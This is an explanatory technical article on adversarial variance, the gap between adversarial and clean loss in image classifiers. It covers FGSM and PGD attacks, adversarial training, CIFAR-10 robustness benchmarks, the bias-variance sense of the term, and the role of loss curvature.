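# Adversarial variance: the gap between adversarial and clean loss as a measure of vulnerability

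## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial variance is the average increase in a machine-learning model's loss when an attacker makes small changes to its inputs. The idea belongs to the study of adversarial examples, inputs that often look unchanged to a person but lead a model to a wrong answer. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers.

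### From logits to loss

For each image a classifier computes one number per class, known as a logit. The class with the largest logit is the model's prediction. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, for example, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1.

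Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class, $-\log p_y$. A true-class probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes also assigns 0.1 to the true class, so 2.303 is the loss from guessing on that dataset. The loss has no upper limit. A true-class probability of 0.0001 gives a loss of 9.21, four times the loss from guessing.

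The 0–1 loss is cruder than cross-entropy. It is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over a dataset is the error rate. Suppose an attack lowers the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Cross-entropy rises from 0.105 to 0.511, but the 0–1 loss stays at 0 because the true class still has the highest probability. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 raises cross-entropy by only 0.04 but raises the 0–1 loss from 0 to 1. Training uses cross-entropy because the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

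Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the loss but not the predicted classes. If the logits in the two-class example double to 4.4 and 0, the loss on the first class drops from about 0.105 to 0.012.

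### The perturbation budget

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example for a correctly classified image as a second valid image, within a distance ε of the first, that the classifier assigns to a different class. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, usually written δ, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition does not require the change to be imperceptible to people. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true class should stay the same, and then allow the attacker to use any image within that distance.

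An attacker's budget limits the size of the perturbation, and most papers measure that size with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The customary L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image, each by up to 8 in either direction on the 0 to 255 scale.

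The customary L2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which is not directly comparable to 0.031 because the two numbers are on different scales. An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the image moves each value by only 2.3 levels, while one who concentrates it on a single value can move that value by half its full range. A perturbation that shifts every value by the full eight levels has an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

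Notation for the budget also varies. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) write 8/255 as ε = 8 in *Defense That Attacks*, and some older papers set ε to exactly 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255.

### Finding the perturbation

The attacks that matter most here assume that the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker can then use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has 3,072 components, one for each input value, and each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. Training also uses backpropagation, but to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image.

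The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

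Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights θ, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $y$ is the true class. A colour value of 100 becomes 108 if its slope is positive and 92 if it is negative, whatever the size of the slope. Discarding the size makes sense under the L-infinity norm because the norm limits the change to each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the input, moving every value to its limit in the direction that raises the loss would therefore give the largest increase. FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for logistic regression, which is a linear two-class model. For a neural network it only approximates the worst perturbation, but it can still cause many errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its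 wrong answers.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. Under the L-infinity norm it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α, for instance 2/255, in the direction of its sign.
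3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the valid range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps. Quick tests often use 10 or 20.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

A colour value that starts at 100 and keeps a positive slope goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope has turned negative by then, the fifth step instead takes the value to 106. FGSM cannot adjust to such a change because it uses only the slopes at the original image, which may no longer hold eight levels away. Under the L2 norm, the steps follow the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

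PGD finds a high loss within the budget but isn't guaranteed to find the highest, and a weak attack can make a fragile model look safe. In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

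### Two training objectives

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unmodified images, the clean loss, as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for images under attack:

$$\text{Standard training:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

$$\text{Adversarial training:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

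The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their true classes. When both averages are taken over the whole population the data come from, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, call the first the natural generalization error and the second the adversarial generalization error. In practice, the optimiser uses averages over the training images.

The second objective is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. In the inner maximisation, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and finds the perturbation of each image that raises its loss the most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it, usually with a few steps of PGD.

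In each training update, the program takes a batch of images, holds the weights fixed and runs, say, ten PGD steps on each image. It computes the loss on the resulting images, using their original labels, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. It then discards the perturbations, because they were fitted to the old weights, and starts afresh on the next batch. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so an update with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as much computation as one in standard training.

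Much research has tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. Awad and colleagues used a variant called free adversarial training, which replays each batch several times and uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image. Wang and colleagues started with standard training and then switched to adversarial training, which reduced computation by 8% to 25% and gave comparable or better robustness.

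The approach goes back to the early work on FGSM, in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an objective that gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss on FGSM images. Its error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images when trained with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so a network can learn to tolerate them and still be vulnerable to a perturbation in which every change pushes the same way. The 17.9% error rate was measured in 2014 against a one-step attack of the kind used in training, so it is weak evidence of how the network would have performed against PGD.

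### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the current record

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack with a stated norm and perturbation budget. An input that the model misclassifies before the attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

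Either figure can be measured on training data, the examples used to fit the model's weights, or on held-out data, which come from the same source but aren't used in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and published accuracies normally refer to the test images. The experiments in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for instance, started from all 10,000 test images. One adversarially trained model classified 8,706 of them correctly before any attack, a clean accuracy of 87.06%. Researchers often use a third set, the validation images, to decide which version of a model to keep.

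For robust accuracy, AutoAttack has become the default benchmark, as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, describe it. The main public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models. Its maintainers, in *RobustBench*, also invite outsiders to submit evaluations with attacks designed for a particular defence, in case AutoAttack has overrated it. The leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has established for each model. Three of its entries for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, mark out the range:

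| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First place, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Under attack, the model with standard training misclassifies every image it had classified correctly. The first-place model misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without the attack and about 2,000 more with it. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

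That first-place result dates from 2024, and the leaderboard had nothing newer as of July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the model first. The highest score on the leaderboard in both 2025 and 2026 is therefore 73.71%, although a better model may exist that nobody has submitted. Bunzel gives the record as 75.28%, for MeanSparse, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone. A version of PGD adapted to the component that MeanSparse adds lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

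Typical results are much lower. Across the 98 adversarially trained models on this leaderboard, Bunzel found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Small networks trained with fast methods still score slightly below that robust average. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the strongest previously published fast training method. Extra data can raise the robust accuracy of a network of similar size much further. A PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reaches 58.50%.

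## What adversarial variance is, and what else carries the name

A classifier's adversarial variance is its adversarial loss minus its clean loss. The adversarial loss is its average loss on inputs that an attacker has changed, within the budget, to raise the loss. Every classifier has both losses, regardless of how its developers trained it.

### The definition

For a single input $x$ with true class $y$, the adversarial variance of a classifier $f_\theta$ is

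$$V(x,y) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y).$$

With cross-entropy loss, the gap equals $\log(p/p')$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the true class before and after the attack. An attack that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 adds log 1.5, or 0.405, to the loss. Halving the probability always adds 0.693, whether it falls from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

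For a sample of $n$ inputs, adversarial variance is the average of the individual increases:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V(x_i, y_i).$$

Suppose an attack on three images lowers the true-class probability of one from 0.9 to 0.6, leaves another at 0.8, and lowers the last from 0.3 to 0.1. The increases in cross-entropy loss are 0.405, 0 and 1.099, and their average is 0.501.

For the whole distribution that the data come from, an expectation replaces the average:

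$$V = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

The average over held-out images estimates this value. The average over the training images can be misleading, because the optimiser fitted the weights to those images.

Adversarial variance is the difference between adversarial and clean loss. It has the same units as the loss and can be computed for a single model and a single image. It is not a variance in the statistical sense, which is the average squared distance of several values from their mean.

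A value of adversarial variance means little without the model, data, loss function, norm, budget and attack used to measure it. With cross-entropy loss, the gap depends on the scale of the logits. If an attack lowers the true-class probability from 0.9 to 0.1 in a two-class problem, the loss rises by 2.20. Doubling all the logits raises that increase to 4.39. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the exact maximum can only stay the same or grow. A real attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured value is at most the exact one.

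Adversarial variance cannot be negative if the maximum is exact. The attacker can choose δ = 0, which leaves the input unchanged, so the maximum loss is at least the clean loss for every input, and therefore for every average. But a real attack can finish at a point where the loss is lower than at the start, so measured values are sometimes negative.

### The same quantity under other names

Several papers define the loss gap under other names. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, call the average increase in loss after an attack "adversarial damage". They reserve "adversarial vulnerability" for the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class.

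With the 0–1 loss, damage is the drop in accuracy, and it is never larger than vulnerability. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. An attacker can make it misclassify 30 of those 90, and can move 6 of the other 10 from one wrong class to another. The damage is 0.30, because 30 images became errors, but the vulnerability is 0.36, because 36 images changed class. The two are equal if the model makes no errors before the attack, since every change of class is then a new error.

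When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the gradient of the loss to approximate the damage, they write the damage as the largest absolute change in the loss, which also counts decreases. Suppose an attacker could raise the loss on an image from 3.0 to 3.2, or lower it to 1.0. The damage would be 2.0 by that formula and 0.2 by the definition of adversarial variance. The two measures agree for very small budgets, where reversing a perturbation reverses its effect on the loss.

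Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, define "adversarial vulnerability" as the loss gap for one example: its loss after a particular attack minus its loss before. They tracked this gap, measured with a 50-step PGD attack, for every CIFAR-10 training image while adversarially training a PreActResNet-18. The adversarial loss on the training set fell overall. The average gap, however, rose for the most vulnerable tenth of the images and fell for the least vulnerable tenth, a difference that an average over the whole set would not show.

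In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) measured an "average maximal loss variation" on test images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the average was 0.027 under an attack with a budget of 1/255, 0.059 at 2/255 and 0.134 at 4/255. For a network trained with a budget of 16/255, the corresponding values were 0.022, 0.044 and 0.089.

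The standard deviation across images was larger than the average in every case. In one, the standard deviation was 0.249 and the average was 0.134. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the misclassified images, whose losses change more than those of correctly classified ones. The standard deviation measures how much the images differ. The average is still precise, because with 10,000 test images, a standard deviation of 0.249 gives a standard error of only about 0.0025.

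Statisticians usually call expected loss "risk", so adversarial variance is adversarial risk minus standard risk. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) studies this difference mainly for an attacker who can shift the whole distribution of inputs. The limit applies to the distance between the old and new distributions, so the attacker can move some inputs further than others. The usual attacker, who can move each input up to a fixed distance, is a limiting case.

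For linear regression with squared loss, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the adversarial risk exactly when the limit ε applies to the root-mean-square distance:

$$\text{AR}(\theta) = \Big(\sqrt{\text{SR}(\theta)} + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\Big)^2.$$

AR is the adversarial risk, SR the standard risk and θ the vector of regression weights. If the standard risk is 1 and $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ is 0.5, the adversarial risk is 2.25 and the gap is 1.25. A fixed budget for each input gives a smaller gap. An input with prediction error $r$ has an attacked loss of $(|r| + 0.5)^2$, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the average gap is about 1.05. The shifting attacker raises the average loss further by using more of the budget on inputs where the error is already large. Two papers can therefore both report adversarial risk minus standard risk at the same ε but measure different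 quantities.

### The bias-variance meaning

In the research literature, "adversarial variance" usually means a different quantity, which is a variance in the statistical sense. It comes from the bias-variance decomposition, a standard way to split a model's expected error. Across many networks of the same kind, each trained on a fresh sample of data, bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is how far the individual predictions scatter around that average.

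Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended the decomposition to attacked inputs. Let $f_T$ be the model trained on sample $T$, with class probabilities as its output, and let $y$ be a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For each model, $\delta_T$ is the perturbation that raises that model's squared loss the most. The average attacked prediction is $\bar{f} = \mathbb{E}_T[f_T(x+\delta_T)]$, and

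$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_T(x+\delta_T) - y\rVert^2}_{\text{adversarial risk}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{f} - y\rVert^2}_{\text{adversarial bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_T(x+\delta_T) - \bar{f}\rVert^2}_{\text{adversarial variance}}.$$

The expectations are taken over inputs and training samples. "Prediction variance under attack" is a clearer name for the last term, because the term measures how much models trained on different data disagree when an attacker perturbs the input separately for each model.

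Nobody has an unlimited supply of training sets, so Yu and colleagues estimate the term by dividing the one they have:

1. Split the training set at random into equal parts. For CIFAR-10 they used two parts of 25,000 images.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Attack each model separately on the same test image. They used PGD with 20 steps.
4. Compute the squared distances of the attacked predictions from their mean, and divide the sum by the number of models minus one. With two models, this is half the squared distance between their predictions.
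5. Average over test images and over repeated random splits.

The bias estimate is the measured adversarial risk minus the variance. Both estimates describe networks trained on 25,000 images, half the data.

The loss gap can be large even when this disagreement is zero. Suppose two models, trained on different halves of the data, classify one test image in a two-class problem. Both give the true class a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.1 after it. Each model's cross-entropy loss rises by 2.20, so the adversarial variance is large. Their attacked predictions are identical, so the prediction variance under attack is zero.

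Now suppose one model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, and no perturbation within the budget lowers either probability. Neither loss rises, so the adversarial variance is zero. The attacked predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The squared distance between them is 1.28, and the estimate of prediction variance under attack is half of that, 0.64, the same as without an attack.

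The two quantities are still connected. If the loss is squared error, the loss gap averaged over training samples is adversarial risk minus ordinary risk, and each risk is a bias plus a variance. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_T[V] = (\text{adversarial bias} - \text{clean bias}) + (\text{adversarial variance} - \text{clean variance}),$$

where the variances on the right are prediction variances. Disagreement between models adds to the loss gap only to the extent that the attack increases it. In the case where both models fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the whole gap comes from bias.

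### Experiments on bias and variance

Yu and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training makes networks worse on clean test images even when they fit the training images almost perfectly. Adversarial training restricts the network, which should increase bias and reduce variance, but it also seems to produce a more jagged boundary between classes, which should increase variance. To find out which effect explains the worse performance, they trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 20/255 and measured bias and variance on clean test images.

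Bias rose steadily with the training budget and made up most of the error. Variance first rose and then fell. It peaked near the smallest budget at which the network could no longer fit the attacked training images, which they defined as a training error under attack above 2%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet (a larger collection of photographs), and with L2 budgets. It also appeared when they added fresh random noise to each training batch. When they added noise to the images only once, before training, bias and variance both kept rising instead.

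They also tested the jagged-boundary idea on artificial data. Variance rose steadily with the budget in two dimensions, which is how textbooks usually draw adversarial training. In 20 dimensions it rose and then fell, as it did for images, so the two-dimensional drawings are a poor guide to high dimensions.

These results are for clean inputs. For attacked inputs, the curves changed with the strength of the test attack. Under stronger attacks, both bias and prediction variance fell steadily as the training budget grew. Prediction variance was small compared with bias at every attack strength. Adding unlabelled images to the training data reduced both terms, while starting from an adversarially pre-trained network mainly reduced bias. If bias dominates, a method that only makes models agree can remove just a small part of the error under attack.

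The earlier *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them with perturbations of increasing size. As the perturbations grew, the variance of accuracy between networks rose and then fell, because strong attacks drove every network's accuracy close to zero and left little room for differences. The variance of the loss kept growing in almost all cases, but here too it stayed small compared with the increase in bias.

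Aboutalebi and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training such as the initial weights. Their variance therefore reflects chance in the training process, whereas splitting the data also captures the effect of training on different images. In a separate test on simulated regression data, they built one perturbation to raise bias and another to raise variance. The variance attack made the models' predictions differ more but hardly changed the bias, so the two can change separately. On images, where ordinary attacks aim to raise the loss, most of the change was in bias.

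### Use in adversarial distillation

Lee and Chung (December 2025) used the name in its bias-variance sense in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. In adversarial distillation, a small student network trains on attacked images to match the outputs of a large, robust teacher. They wanted to know why some of the most robust teachers produce weak students.

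Their version of the decomposition uses cross-entropy. It replaces the ordinary mean with the geometric mean of the attacked predictions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The variance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between this mean and the individual predictions. For the two models that disagree at 0.9 and 0.1, this variance is 0.51, while the squared version gives 0.64, so values from the two versions are not comparable. Like Yu and colleagues, they trained students on two halves of CIFAR-10 and repeated the split twice.

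The students were ResNet-18 networks. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The last column shows how many points the student's test accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from its best epoch, or pass through the training data, to its final one.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Prediction variance under attack | Fall from best to final epoch |
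|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.0059 | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.0267 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 0.0834 | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 0.3058 | 7.01 |

The WideResNet-94-16 was the most robust of the four teachers, yet its student was eight points less robust than the least robust teacher's student. The two teachers with poor students were also very confident on images perturbed to fool the student. When Lee and Chung gave more weight to images on which the WideResNet-94-16 was less confident, prediction variance fell from 0.0834 to 0.0385 and the late decline in accuracy shrank from 5.44 to 0.93 points.

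They conclude that high variance causes robust overfitting, in which robustness on held-out data declines while the adversarial loss on the training data keeps falling. They have good evidence that the two are linked, but weaker evidence that variance causes the overfitting. In one experiment they mixed the true labels into the outputs of the WideResNet-70-16, which made its guidance more confident, and the students' variance and overfitting both increased. The added confidence could have caused each increase separately. None of the variances in the table measures how much an attack raised a student's loss.

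### Adversarial certainty

A similar name belongs to a third quantity, which involves neither a clean loss nor a second model. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, define adversarial certainty as the variance of one model's logits on an attacked input, averaged over inputs. For a problem with $m$ classes and attacked logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with mean $\bar{z}$, the value for one input is

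$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(z_k - \bar{z})^2.$$

Logits of 2.2 and 0 have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 1.21. The variance is the same whichever class has the larger logit, so it can be high whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong. The true class affects the result only through the attack, which uses it to choose the perturbation.

In the example with two models, adversarial certainty is 1.21 both when the attack moves the two models from 0.9 to 0.1 and when one model stays at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. It therefore cannot distinguish a large loss gap with no disagreement from disagreement with no loss gap. If the attack instead moved both models from 0.9 to 0.5, each model's logits would be equal and adversarial certainty would be zero, although each model's loss would have risen by 0.59.

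Zhang and colleagues introduced adversarial certainty to study robust overfitting. On attacked training images, the network from the final epoch had higher adversarial certainty than the network from the epoch with the best robust test accuracy. They took this as a sign that overconfidence harms robustness on new data, and designed a training method that lowers adversarial certainty.

The spread of a model's outputs can also have the opposite interpretation. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses a modified standard deviation of one model's outputs to estimate how vulnerable an individual example is. It treats a low spread as a sign of vulnerability, because the classes have similar scores and a small change to the input could change the prediction.

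## Why loss rises under attack: gradients, curvature and input size

When the perturbation budget is small, the loss gap depends mainly on how steeply the loss changes with each input value. At larger budgets, it also depends on curvature, which is how those slopes change as the input changes. The gap tends to be larger for larger images because an attacker can change every pixel at once and the effects add up.

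### The first-order estimate

Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss on an input whose true class stays fixed, and let $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$ be its gradient, which has one slope $g_i$ for each input value. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly a tilted plane, so a perturbation δ changes it by the sum of each slope times the change in that value:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

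In the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss, a small change to input value $i$ changes the loss by the size of that change times the slope $g_i$. Under an L-infinity budget, each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, so it can add at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. The FGSM perturbation changes every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so it adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. For example, if an input has three values with slopes 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.1, the attacker changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss rises by about 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08.

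Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points straight along the gradient and adds ε times the gradient's Euclidean length, or 0.055 in the same example. Both cases follow one rule. For any norm that limits the perturbation, the dual norm of the gradient is the largest increase available per unit of budget:

$$\lVert g\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert u\rVert \le 1} \sum_i g_i u_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(x,y) \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_*.$$

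Averaged over inputs, adversarial variance is about ε times the average dual norm of the gradient (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019). The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

The L1 norm appears because the attacker changes each input value in the direction that raises the loss, so the effects add up. Suppose the loss has a slope of the same size $a$ with respect to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. An L-infinity attack then adds $3{,}072\,\varepsilon a$ to the loss. If each value instead moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the loss typically changes by only $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times $\varepsilon a$, and it is as likely to fall as to rise.

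### An exact case: the linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) starts its analysis from this formula. Let the true class $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is its weight vector. The margin $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

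An L-infinity attacker lowers the margin as far as possible by moving each input value by ε in the direction that its weight makes harmful. The margin falls by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the adversarial loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\big).$$

Suppose a model has 100 input features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the attack has a budget of 0.1. The L1 norm of the weights is 10, so the attack lowers every margin by 1. The table shows the result for an input with a margin of 2, the same input with a tenth of the budget, and a misclassified input.

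| Margin | Fall in margin | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Loss gap | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.186 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.0125 | 0.0119 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.127 | 3.049 | 0.922 | 0.881 |

The first-order estimate multiplies the fall in margin by the slope of the loss at the original input. For logistic loss, that slope equals the probability the model gives to the wrong class, which is 0.119 at a margin of 2. The slope rises to 0.269 as the margin falls to 1, but the estimate uses 0.119 throughout, so it is about a third lower than the true gap. With a perturbation a tenth as large, the slope hardly changes and the estimate is only 4% too low. Logistic loss curves upwards everywhere, so the first-order estimate is never too high for a linear model.

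The misclassified input has the same fall in margin, but its loss rises about five times as much because the loss's slope there is already close to its maximum of 1. If each of the 100 values of the correctly classified input instead moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the loss rises by only about 0.0005 on average.

### Curvature and local linearity

The next term of the Taylor expansion accounts for the change in slope:

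$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how much each slope changes when each input value changes. In the linear example with a margin of 2, this term raises the estimate from 0.119 to 0.172, much closer to the true gap of 0.186. Higher-order terms make up the rest.

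For a neural network, the Hessian of one CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, and even a complete Hessian describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measured the largest error that the first-order estimate makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x)-g^\top\delta\big|.$$

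The change in loss under any allowed perturbation is then at most $|g^\top\delta| + \gamma$, so the loss gap is at most $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_* + \gamma$. The gap is also at least $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_* - \gamma$, because the attacker can choose the perturbation that maximizes $g^\top\delta$. In the linear example, γ is 0.067, and the upper limit of 0.119 + 0.067 equals the true gap.

Qin and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tracked γ on the training images. When the training attack used one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10, more than four times the loss from guessing, so the slope at an image was almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had a robust accuracy of 0%, while those trained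 with 4, 8 and 16 steps all reached about 46%. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce a loss surface whose gradients mislead the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking.

They then trained networks to minimise the clean loss plus penalties on γ and on the first-order change. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, this gave 47.0% robust accuracy after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours for adversarial training. With a budget of 16/255 both methods failed, with robust accuracies of 6.1% and 6.3%.

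Penalising γ alone also worked on CIFAR-10, where a network trained this way with two-step attacks reached 44.5%. With cross-entropy, penalising curvature also limits the slope, because the loss cannot fall below zero. If the loss slopes steeply at an image the model classifies with confidence, it must soon level off in the downhill direction, and that bend counts towards γ.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. It also reported that penalising curvature directly made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. Qin and colleagues ran stronger tests on CIFAR-10, in which their own version of the curvature penalty reached 45.4% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training with the same architecture. Low curvature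 accounts for much of the robustness that adversarial training provides, but apparently not all of it.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gap

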